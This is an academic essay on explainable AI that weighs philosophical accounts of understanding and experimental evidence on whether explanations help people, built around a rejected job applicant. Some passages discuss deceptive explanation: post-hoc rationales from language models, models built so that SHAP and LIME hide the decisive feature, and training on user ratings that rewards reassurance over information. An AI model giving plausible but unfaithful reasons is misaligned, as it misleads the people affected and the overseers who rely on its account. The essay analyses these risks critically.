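Suppose the company replaces the formula with a large language model, which reads each application and writes a paragraph of reasons for its decision. April would find the paragraph easier to read than a list of weights, and she could ask follow-up questions. But the paragraph is more model-generated text, and its fluency is no evidence that the reasons in it produced the decision.

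Páez made a related point about earlier systems: natural-language explanations come closest to the causal explanations people use in everyday life, but they are not factive, however plausible they seem. He quoted Ehsan and colleagues, who in 2018 compared such explanations to human rationalizations. People often don't fully know why they acted as they did and make up plausible reasons when pressed, and others still accept these reasons as some insight into their minds. That is true, but an employer who rejected April wouldn't satisfy her, or a court, with reasons he made up when pressed.

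Whether a model writes its reasons before or after making a decision may matter. Reasons it writes afterward can't have influenced the decision. If it writes out its reasoning first, the decision can depend on that text, but the text may still omit something else that affected the result.

The company can partly check such an account by changing the application. If the model writes that it rejected April for lack of experience, the company can submit the same application with more experience, and then the original application without the gap. If the model rejects the first and accepts the second, experience was probably not the deciding reason. The company would need to repeat this with many applications, since a single result may be a fluke. Such checks can expose a false account, but they can't show that the model went through the steps it described, because a model could respond to the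 right factors and still combine them differently. Researchers would have to trace its internal mechanisms to find that out.

The comparison with scientific models helps separate acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones. If the gap decided the matter but the model's explanation gives experience as the reason, April is in the position of the man who blames vandals for his burnt house. If the explanation gives the gap as the reason and leaves out a thousand tiny influences that together changed nothing, it may be a good idealization. April can't tell from reading the explanation which kind she has received.

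### How much may be false

The table shows what each position allows and what its supporters would probably think if the company gave April the rule without its exception. These verdicts are inferences from the positions.

| Position | What may be false | "Every long gap costs 15 points", said to April |
|---|---|---|
| Strict factivism | nothing that the person accepts, though much may be missing | gives no understanding as a general rule; "your gap cost you 15 points" could |
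| Moderate factivism | minor points | depends on whether the exception is central to her question |
| Sullivan and Khalifa | parts that are merely convenient | only the true parts have any value for understanding |
| Elgin | even large distortions, if they reveal a real pattern | may reveal that gaps are costly, but hides the role of the test |
| Páez | what comprehensibility requires, if users know the limits | unacceptable until the company states the limits |
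| Fleisher | features with little influence on the pattern of interest | acceptable for why she scored 53, but not for what to do next |
| Sullivan | whatever makes no difference for the purpose, if users recognise the limits | fails, because nothing tells her about the exception |
| Rudin | very little in high-stakes decisions | the company should show her the formula |

The philosophers disagree more about why good simplifications work than about which ones are good. None of their positions supports telling the applicant with 85 that she will lose 15 points for her gap. Even Elgin, who allows the largest departures from the truth, requires a falsehood to reveal something real about the case.

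Sullivan's position seems the most useful for choosing explanations, because the same false rule can be harmless for one question and harmful for another. But applying it would take considerable work, since the company would have to find out which questions applicants want to answer, test the rule on the cases those questions involve, and check that applicants notice the limits it states. Philosophical argument can't settle that last point, because people may read a warning about a rule's limits and still apply the rule everywhere.

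## What experiments show about whether explanations increase understanding

A company can find out whether applicants notice the limits of a rule only by asking them. Researchers who propose new ways of explaining AI systems could likewise test their methods on the people meant to benefit, but few do.

### How rarely researchers test the claim

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found human evaluations in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. The papers came from a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. Only 253 had titles or abstracts suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. Suh and colleagues read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that another 109 contained no human evaluation.

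This result depends heavily on the search terms. The first search looked for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The second search also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" isn't on this list, so a paper that mentions "a user study with 200 participants" is included only if it also uses one of the listed phrases. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested 147 people in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, but the title and abstract contain none of these phrases. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers and papers not in English.

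The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users. That is well above 7%, though most of the papers still had no such evaluation. Some papers don't need one, such as those that use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries that other experts can check directly, but Suh and colleagues think there are few of these.

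The 128 human studies vary considerably in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found a method explainable, or whether they preferred it to a clearly worse alternative. A method could do well on such questions without helping anyone understand a system. Many of the papers without a human evaluation assumed that an explanation would work because it was short or in ordinary language.

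### What different tests measure

The simplest test is to ask people how well they understand. Chromik and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 and explained the levels to participants. People at level 1 think they can name the features a model uses. At level 4 they think they understand the relative importance of the features, and at level 7 they think they also understand how much each value matters and how the values interact. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they measure only how well people think they understand.

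Other tests require people to use what they have understood. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the system's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Researchers call a system *simulatable* to the degree that people can make such predictions correctly.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two ways participants can do well on a prediction test without understanding the model. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of a case can read off the answer. Participants can also solve the task themselves. An experienced recruiter would agree with a good hiring system about most applicants without knowing how it worked. Hase and Bansal therefore tested participants on different cases from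 the ones they explained, and balanced cases that the model got right with cases that it got wrong.

Researchers can also test whether people notice a system's faults. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), for example, examines whether explanations help users diagnose the limitations of a system that answers questions about images. Mueller and colleagues consider it promising to evaluate explanations by having people look for bugs or odd cases. To notice a fault, a person needs to know both what the system does and what it should do. Repairing the fault is harder still. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to improve a classifier after seeing LIME's explanations, but success at such a task also depends on skills that explanations don't provide.

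A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the company gives its hiring manager the three weights and a rule that deducts 15 points for every long gap. It tells April her score, the pass mark and the complete gap rule, including the exception, but not the weights.

| Test | The hiring manager | April |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of a new applicant with marks of 80, 70 and 60 and no gap | right: 73 points and an interview | can only guess |
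| Predict April's result with a test mark of 80 | wrong: expects 54 points and a rejection | right: expects an interview, since she would get the 15 points back |
| Notice that the program has wrongly deducted 15 points from someone with a long gap and a test mark of 85 | misses it, because her own rule deducts them too | notices it |
| Repair the program | can't | can't |

If the company tested only new applicants without gaps, it would conclude that the manager understood the system and April didn't, but it would conclude the opposite if it tested only changes to April's test mark.

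In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who saw a transparent model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its mistakes. The AI Act requires overseers to be able to notice faults. A company that chose between two displays by how well its overseers predicted the system's outputs might therefore pick the one that made them worse at noticing faults.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

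Self-ratings would still be useful if people who felt they understood something usually did. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002 with everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

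Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices higher before trying to explain them than afterwards, and called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in children and in experts.

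Chromik and colleagues list several likely causes. People who can name the main parts of a device may assume that they know how the parts work. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation of a device would include, whereas people can easily tell whether they know the capital of France. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. April could make either mistake. She can name the three marks and the gap, and she may know how to get an interview next time, so she may feel that she understands the system without knowing how it combines the marks and the gap.

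However, a drop in someone's rating of their own understanding doesn't necessarily show that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so trying to explain a zipper might make people more modest about their understanding of other things too.

### The same illusion with AI explanations

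Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among people without technical training who used explanations of an AI system. Participants acted as private lenders on a website, where a model used seven facts about each applicant to predict how likely they were to default on a loan. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants saw 16 applications at a time in a table, which used SHAP's feature attributions to shade each fact red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could also look at other applications or invent one and see what the model predicted.

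A moderator guided 40 people through the experiment by video call, and another 107 did it on their own online. The people who worked alone began by studying the model's predictions for five minutes without explanations. All participants then explored the explanations, described in writing how the model worked, took a prediction test, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding on the 7-point scale, and the table gives the average ratings.

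| Rating after | With a moderator (40 people) | Alone (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations at first made people who worked alone feel that they understood the model better. By the end, 72% of them, and 63% of the participants who had a moderator, rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. On average, those who worked alone ended up less sure of their understanding than before they had seen any explanation.

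Writing a description led about half the people with a moderator to lower their ratings of their own understanding, but only a quarter of those without one. The people with a moderator also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7. Asking people to explain a system to themselves may therefore correct their overconfidence only if they make a real effort.

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked participants to choose one of five ranges for an applicant's risk, and two asked them to pick the applicant with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9 right (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Participants got 2.85 right with a moderator and 2.66 without, about one more than guessing would give. That is a small margin for people who had rated their own understanding above the middle of the scale, which was supposed to mean that they understood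 the relative importance of the features.

The experiment shows that participants overestimated what they understood, but not how much the explanations had added to it. They took the test only once, after seeing the explanations, so there is no earlier score for comparison. The explanations may have taught them something, but some of their advantage over guessing could also have come from common sense about loans.

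Six participants thought aloud as they worked. All of them realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some noticed, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas had a high predicted risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected it. April's attribution hides the role of her test mark in the same way. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the reasons given for single predictions but struggled to judge how typical those reasons were of the model.

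### Predicting a model before and after explanations

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare how well people predict a model's output with and without it. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had isolated this effect. They collected over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One task was to predict whether a model would judge a film review to be positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year, based on a table of facts about them.

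In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's outputs for 70% of new inputs and 63% of changed inputs, on average.

Hase and Bansal compared five methods of explanation. LIME lists weighted features. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same output whenever it applies. Prototype shows the most similar case from a set the model has learned, and Decision Boundary shows a series of changes that would reverse the output. Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they had seen each kind of explanation. It groups the same responses first by kind of data and then by kind of test.

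| Method | Film reviews | Income data | New inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Given the margin of error, LIME's true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because participants saw the examples twice and every group received explanations the second time. Prototype is a different model, built to produce its own explanations, so its gain doesn't come from explaining the same black box.

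The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless either. Composite's gain of 7.4 points on changed inputs, for instance, is compatible with a true gain of 16 points or a small loss. An experiment of this size can easily miss an effect that would matter in practice.

Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, but these ratings didn't predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the model's output on changed inputs. They rated Composite among the best, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions with either kind of data. A company that chose its explanations by such ratings might well have picked Composite for the income data, where LIME improved predictions much more.

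Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which highlighting parts of an image didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. Treviso and Martins found some explanations useful when participants had to predict the output from the explanation alone. That is a different task, though, because an explanation may reveal one output without helping people predict what the model will do next.

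The setting also seems to matter. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved lay people's understanding of a student admissions system. Bove and colleagues tried interactive explanations for car insurance and found the opposite effect, which they suggested might be due to the difference in subject. In another study the paper cites, on an automated financial adviser, SHAP explanations didn't improve users' understanding or help them decide how much to trust the advice.

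### Explanations in ordinary language

Much of this evidence is about feature attributions for fairly small models. A language model can instead explain an answer in sentences and respond to questions, which might avoid some of the difficulties people have with weights and coloured tables. But an easier format could also strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, because people find little to puzzle over.

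Researchers have begun to measure how much such explanations help people predict a language model's behavior. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites work from 2025 that extended counterfactual simulation from classification to text generation. Explanations helped more on tasks that required a skill than on tasks that required knowledge. A plausible reason is that people can apply an explained method to new cases. If a model explains how it adds up a list of numbers, you can work out what it will do with another list, but you learn little about whether it knows one country's capital from its explanation of how it knows another's.

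Explanations from newer methods seem to help with some tasks and do little for others, much like those from older methods. The evidence for this isn't strong, though. Much of the recent work also replaces human participants with language models, and how well one model predicts another doesn't directly show what a person would understand.

In interviews, Schmude and colleagues asked 24 people, most of whom knew little about AI, whether an organisation should adopt a particular system. Half considered an algorithm that predicted job seekers' chances of employment, and half considered a health wristband for older people. In two 15-minute phases, participants could ask a researcher any question and get a spoken answer. The explanations came from a human, but the arrangement is close to what a good chatbot would offer.

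After the conversation, four participants rated their understanding higher, six rated it lower, and most didn't change their rating. One said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Others had given high initial ratings for poor reasons, such as one who cited late-night television programmes about AI. Several said at the end that they were missing something but couldn't say what, so they didn't know what else to ask. April would be in the same position with a chatbot if she had never suspected that the gap and the test mark interact.

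Participants who gave a lower rating after the conversation may still have learned from it. Schmude and colleagues note that new information can make people feel that they understand less while they actually understand more, because they become aware of what they don't know. The participants took no prediction test, so it is unknown whether this happened here. Self-ratings can be too low as well as too high, as when Chromik's participants overestimated their understanding after seeing explanations.

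### Trust without understanding

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make people feel that a system is more trustworthy without improving their understanding or performance. Interviews by Schmude and colleagues partly support this. Nine participants became more confident in their decision about the system, regardless of whether they thought their understanding had improved. But confidence in a decision isn't the same as trust in the system, since a person can also become more confident that an organisation should reject it.

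People often accept explanations without examining them. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and engineers took the pictures from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems. In another study, by Collaris and colleagues, users didn't question explanations even when the researchers provoked them to. But explanations don't always increase trust. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions an experiment in which a model guessed people's ages from images, and highlighting the important parts of an image had no effect on trust.

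Explanations that reassure people without informing them would be a serious problem if the explainer wanted that effect. Suppose April's company wants fewer complaints and tests two messages. One thanks applicants for their interest and says the company carefully weighed their education, experience and test results. The other states the gap rule and its exception. Applicants may well prefer the friendly message and rate it as clearer, but only the second gives April grounds to object. If the company asks only about satisfaction, it may choose the less informative message, even if nobody there intended to deceive her.

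An organisation that did intend to deceive could build a model like those Sullivan cites, for which SHAP and LIME fail to reveal the feature that matters most, and show applicants an innocent-looking explanation produced by a respected method. Applicants could even pass a prediction test using that explanation, if the organisation chose cases in which the hidden feature made no difference. None of the experiments described here involved an explainer with a motive to mislead, so they don't show how often people would notice the deception. But if data scientists take honest explanations at face value, April probably wouldn't recognise a dishonest one.

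The same danger could arise with language models. If developers trained a model on users' ratings of its explanations, they would reward it for whatever makes readers feel informed. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people already tend to think they know what they could easily look up or ask an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they regard the source as an authority. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with what Chromik and colleagues found.

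### Which explanations help with what

The best evidence that explanations increase understanding comes from tests in which people predict the output of a model that uses a few meaningful features. LIME helped students predict a model that used facts about people's lives, but it gave them almost no help with a model that used film reviews. A likely reason is that a weight for education can be useful for the next person, while a weight for a particular word is useful only if the word appears in the next review. Showing people similar cases may help them predict how a change to the input affects the output, although the only clear evidence for this comes from a model designed to work with such cases. Highlighting parts of images has had disappointing results.

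There is less reason to think that explanations of single outputs teach people how a whole system works. Chromik's participants could look at as many explained applications as they liked and still did only slightly better than guessing. This supports Páez's preference for models of the whole system over explanations of single outputs. But experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing a model in full can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

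How people feel about an explanation is poor evidence of how well they understood it. Ratings failed to predict performance in Hase and Bansal's experiment, and fell sharply in Chromik's once people saw their scores. Ratings can still be worth collecting alongside a test of understanding. If applicants rate their understanding highly but then get most predictions wrong, the company learns that its message makes them overconfident, which neither measure could show alone.

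The experiments support neither the general claim that explanations increase understanding nor the claim that they don't. Many of the disappointing results come from small experiments, and a method that fails with one kind of data may work with another. A company that wants to know whether its message increases understanding would do better to test it on its own applicants than to rely on results from experiments with film reviews.

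For a simple test of this kind, the company could divide 300 volunteers at random into three groups. One group would get only a score, another would also get the weights and the rule that every long gap deducts 15 points, and the last would get the weights and the rule with its exception. Everyone would then predict the results of the same new applicants, say what would have changed April's result, and look for a wrongly calculated score. The cases must include people with long gaps and test marks above 80, because otherwise the two rules would appear to work equally well. Before showing the volunteers their results, the company should also ask how well they think they understand the system. If those given the incomplete rule are as confident as those given the complete one, real applicants given the incomplete rule would have no reason to ask what was missing.

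## Whether understanding is the aim or a means to other aims

Suppose the company runs this test and finds that applicants understand the scoring best when told the rule and its exception. Its managers may still ask what anyone gains from this understanding. April wants an interview and fair treatment. Perhaps her understanding of the system matters only so far as it helps her get them.

### The argument in four premises

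Researchers who want explanations to increase understanding usually want something further as well. One can set out their reasoning as four premises:

1. People have goals for AI systems, such as fairness, accountability and safety.
2. To reach these goals, someone must judge whether the system is fair, safe and so on.
3. To judge a system, a person must understand it.
4. Explanations are a good way to produce that understanding.

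Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to aim explanations at understanding, but only as a means to the goals. That reason would disappear if people could reach the goals more easily in some other way.

Páez argued in 2019 that the usual goals of explainable AI, such as transparency and trust, are underspecified, and that explanation methods lack a well-defined goal until someone defines what it means for a person to understand a model. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* likewise defines transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. Páez later proposed renaming the field "understandable AI".

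He is right that a company can't tell whether its message has made applicants understand the system until it decides what counts as understanding. But this shows only that understanding needs a definition if it is the goal. A company could instead want its explanations to help applicants spot wrongly recorded test marks. That goal is also well defined, and the company could measure success by counting the corrections.

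In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues proposed a model that connects explanations to such goals. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar one, in which an explanation method supplies information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects how far the person's goals, or desiderata, are satisfied. The situation influences the last two steps. For instance, people probably need to understand more when a system helps a court sentence someone than when little is at stake.

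Langer and colleagues argue that the other benefits of an explanation depend on understanding. Their model also helps locate failures. If April reads the company's message and still can't say how the gap affected her score, the company should improve the message, but a clearer message won't help her if she already understands the rule and objects to it.

### Being fair and being known to be fair

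Langer and colleagues collected 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications. Most of these publications claim that explanations help to satisfy the desiderata but don't test the claim. A few desiderata, such as learning how to use a system or gaining scientific insight from it, are so close to understanding that it makes little sense to ask whether understanding is a means to them.

Not every system or goal calls for an explanation. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews several arguments for this, including Robbins's point that nobody minded being unable to explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, because its moves couldn't harm anyone. Some goals may also be illegitimate. The passenger of a driverless car may want it to put her survival before everyone else's, and an applicant may want an explanation to game a test.

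Langer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of satisfaction for the remaining goals. *Substantial* satisfaction of the goal of fairness requires that the system be fair. *Epistemic* satisfaction requires that a person be able to tell whether, and to what extent, it is fair. April could have epistemic satisfaction without substantial satisfaction if she found out that the system was unfair.

Explanations can help people judge whether any goal has been met (epistemic satisfaction), but often help to meet it (substantial satisfaction) only indirectly. If a regulator learns from an explanation that a system breaks an ethical rule, the system will keep breaking it until somebody changes the system. With some goals the two are closely connected. A manager who understands a recommendation better can judge how much freedom she still has to make her own decision, and can also decide more freely.

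Understanding can even work against a goal. A manager who learns where the hiring system fails can better judge how far to trust it, but she will probably trust it less. Langer and colleagues mention an experiment in which additional information about an automated selection system made participants see it as more transparent but accept it less. Páez also denies that understanding guarantees trust. Trusting a system means deciding to act on its outputs, and two people who understand it equally well may be willing to take different risks.

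The distinction between the two kinds of satisfaction is a problem for the premise that someone must judge the system. If the company deletes the gap rule just to shorten the program, the system may become fairer without anyone having judged it. But a company that never checks its system is relying on luck, and it won't notice if a later change brings the penalty back. Accountability can't come about by luck, because people can't hold the company to account without judging what it did. The premise therefore seems strictly true of goals like accountability and good practical advice for goals like fairness.

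### Pursuing the goals directly

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan agrees that people want interpretable systems for other ends, and concludes that researchers should talk about those ends instead. She challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Words like "interpretable" are hard to define, and she thinks trying to define them distracts researchers from what they want to achieve.

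Discrimination is one of Krishnan's examples. As Buijsman describes her argument, people can find and correct much discrimination by measuring a system's results for different groups, examining its training data, and testing it on artificial data. None of this requires following the steps the system takes to reach an output. Krishnan calls interpretability "one tool among many" against discrimination.

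She argues similarly about disagreements between people and machines. Suppose a recruiter who reads only cover letters and a system that uses only marks favour the same applicant. Since they rely on different evidence, their agreement should make the company more confident. If the recruiter had used the same marks, the agreement would suggest that she had handled them sensibly but would add less evidence about the applicant. The company can find out which evidence the system uses without knowing how the system processes it.

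Buijsman replies that this isn't enough when the manager and the system reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If both use April's marks and her gap, but only the manager would invite her, somebody needs to decide which weighed the facts better. People usually settle such disputes by asking each other for reasons. If the manager learns about the gap rule, she can object that April was on parental leave. If she learns only that the system used the gap, she doesn't know whether the gap affected the result.

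Speith and colleagues reply more generally that different goals often require the same abilities, so researchers who study those abilities don't have to start again with each goal. April must be able to assess her rejection to challenge it, and the manager needs a similar ability to decide when to trust the system. They add that an independent account of understanding helps show how an explanation is supposed to contribute to a goal. For example, if people trust a system more after an explanation, researchers can ask whether they have become better at judging its trustworthiness or have merely been reassured.

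Krishnan could accept almost all of this and still avoid the word "understanding". She could require that April be able to say what would have changed her result, and leave it to philosophers whether April then understands. The choice of word may not matter much in practice, since a company that tested this ability would be doing what Speith and colleagues recommend, whatever it called the test. But Krishnan would have to admit that people need such abilities to achieve some of the goals she wants to pursue directly. She allows that interpretability might also be needed to find causal explanations in science and to win public trust.

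### Relying on a track record

Other critics deny that people need to understand a system before they can justifiably rely on it. Boge cites Durán and Formanek, who argued in 2018 that extensive testing can justify belief in a system's results. Developers can repeatedly train the system on part of the data and test it on the rest, and check whether small changes disrupt its results. The philosophical position behind this is *reliabilism*, which in its simple form holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works.

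London (2019) defends a similar position with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Clinical trials justify using such drugs even if nobody can explain their effects. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories about why a treatment should work. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because on this view people should judge machine learning by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

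Buijsman objects that a drug isn't a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, perhaps because trials showed that it helped patients with similar symptoms. A diagnostic system takes part in the decision, so people may reasonably want to know the reasons for its output too. The analogy is therefore imperfect, but London can answer that the doctor's reason is itself a track record. She could equally say that she accepted the system's diagnosis because trials had shown it to be right in 95% of cases.

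An overall track record is less helpful when it hides large differences between patients. Suppose the system is right about 99% of 900 typical patients and 60% of 100 unusual ones. It is then right about 95% of all patients, and a doctor who knows only this figure will trust the system too much when she sees an unusual patient. Software that detects unusual cases could flag all 100, but it couldn't identify the 40 that the system got wrong. If the doctor saw the system's reasons, she might notice that it had relied on something irrelevant. Buijsman concedes that whether this works is partly an empirical question, and the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does.

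Building a track record also requires finding out whether the system was right. A later biopsy may settle whether a patient had cancer. But nobody will see how April would have done in a job she didn't get, so the company can't count its mistaken rejections in the same way. Even if it could, a record of accurate predictions wouldn't show that the gap rule was fair.

When outcomes are observable and the cases resemble earlier ones, London and his allies therefore seem right that people can rely on a system they don't understand. Even then, somebody has to know that the new cases resemble the old ones. Boge mentions an argument by Duede that people may want to know whether a model obeys certain principles before estimating its reliability. In that case, they would need some understanding of the model to use its track record.

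### Whether explanations supply the understanding

Even if people do need to understand a system to judge it, explanations may not be a good way to help them, and the experiments so far offer only weak evidence that they are.

Robbins thinks that explanations of machine learning are useful only where machine learning isn't needed. To judge an explanation, people must know which considerations are acceptable grounds for a decision. Robbins argues that if they know this, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead. That may be true of April's hiring system, which is already an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to list them in advance. We can tell that someone is driving well, and often whether they had good reasons for what they did, but it is hard to write down a full set of rules for driving. Similarly,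 a manager would see at once that a language model shouldn't reject an accountant for liking chess, although she had never thought of forbidding it.

Durán and Jongsma object on different grounds that people need a reason to believe an explanation tool's picture of how a system works. They then have to make the tool transparent too, and perhaps the tool they use for that. Buijsman replies that not every method leads to this regress. One can check a counterfactual explanation by running the system again. If the company tells April that a test mark of 80 would have got her an interview, anyone with access to the system can enter 80 and see. The objection is more serious for surrogate models, because a few checks can't show that a surrogate is right about the remaining cases.

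The sociologist Elena Esposito treats explanation as communication, which need not convey how the machine works. A manager explaining a decision offers reasons that others can question, not a description of what happened in his brain. If they can make sense of his answers, the conversation has succeeded. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explainable AI often gives up completeness, and even realism, to produce something people can interpret, but from Esposito's point of view that need not be a failure.

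But a conversation can go smoothly and still mislead, as it would if the company gave April a clear but false reason. An explanation therefore has to be true of the decision in some respect, even if it leaves out how the machine works. "You would have got an interview with a test mark of 80" meets this condition. April would also understand from it what she can do to change the result. So Esposito's view is a better objection to the assumption that people must understand how the machine works than to the claim that explanations should produce understanding.

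### Acting for oneself

Suppose the company hires an advocate who finds every unfair rejection and has it reversed. April gets her interview without learning why the system rejected her or how the advocate got the decision reversed. If she needed to understand the system only to get fair treatment, she loses nothing by not understanding it.

Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 argument suggests that April has. Vredenburgh holds that people need explanations for *informed self-advocacy*, which depends partly on two abilities that require insight into how decisions are made. These are *agency*, the ability to navigate a system of rules to reach one's goals, and *accountability*, the ability to hold decision-makers responsible if they fall short of certain standards. April exercises agency if she learns what would get her an interview and retakes the test. To hold the company to account, she also needs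 to know its reasons and be able to ask whether they are good.

This makes understanding more than a tool that could be exchanged for another. Knowing how the pieces move is part of playing chess, because a person who only makes the moves someone else whispers to her isn't really playing. Similarly, even if an advocate can get April the interview, she can't advocate for herself in an informed way without understanding what she is dealing with.

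Even so, the argument shows only that understanding is valuable as part of something else, and people may disagree about how much that other thing matters. Many are happy to leave their taxes to an accountant, and April may prefer a good advocate to an explanation of weights and penalties. Vredenburgh could answer that choosing an advocate is also a way of acting for oneself, and that April can't sensibly choose one unless she knows there may be something to contest.

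The argument also doesn't require April to understand the whole system, only the rules that affect her and the company's justification for them. The program contains only the rules, so she could read all of it without finding out why the company thinks a gap should count against anyone.

### Proximate and ultimate aims

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Buchholz describes explainable AI as a search for means to epistemic ends, such as explaining a certain aspect of a model to a certain kind of person. Boge thinks this describes only the *proximate* aim, and that people who use explanation methods also have an *ultimate* aim, which depends on the context and may have nothing to do with explanation. He takes the distinction from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who asked why a warbler flew south on 25 August. The proximate causes were shorter days and a mass of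 cold air, while the ultimate causes were the lack of food in winter and the bird's genetic disposition.

In Boge's medical example, a conference asked its attendees to imagine that they needed an operation for cancer and could choose a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, or a robot, with a 2% risk. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and the attendees could ask no questions about it. All but one chose the human. If 100 patients chose the human, we would expect 13 more of them to die than if they had chosen the robot. Boge thinks the ultimate aim of explaining such a robot is for patients to consent to the most reliable method, or simply for fewer of them to die.

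Boge speaks of patients consenting to the robot, which takes more than accepting it. A soothing falsehood might be as good as a true explanation at getting patients to accept the robot, but people who agree because someone has misled them haven't properly consented. To consent, though, patients may need to understand the two risks more than the robot's workings.

Boge thinks the ultimate aim in law and ethics is to find out who is responsible. He follows Baum and colleagues, who argue that a manager can bear direct responsibility for rejecting April if he has a suitable explanation of the system's recommendation. For him to be responsible, it may be enough that he could have understood the recommendation. If he has the explanation but doesn't read it, most people would blame him more for the decision.

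Boge claims that ultimate aims vary with the context, not with the individual. That seems doubtful in April's case. She wants a fair chance, the auditor wants to find discrimination, and the company may want fewer complaints, although all three are dealing with the same decision. Langer and colleagues can describe these differences more easily, because they assign goals to groups of people. Boge might answer that the company's private wishes don't determine what explanations are for in a legal dispute, but then he would be talking about the aims people *should* have.

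### Understanding the model and understanding the world

In science, Boge thinks, the ultimate aim is understanding. But scientists want to understand the phenomena they study, and a model interests them mainly as a means to that. A biologist whose model predicts the shapes of proteins wants to know why proteins fold as they do. Even if she uses explanations only to check that the model is reliable, Boge says, she ultimately wants reliable predictions because they help her understand proteins.

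Some philosophers would object that science aims at knowledge, or that only people have aims. Boge replies that people value knowledge partly because it promotes understanding, and that doing science makes people more likely to understand things than any other activity does.

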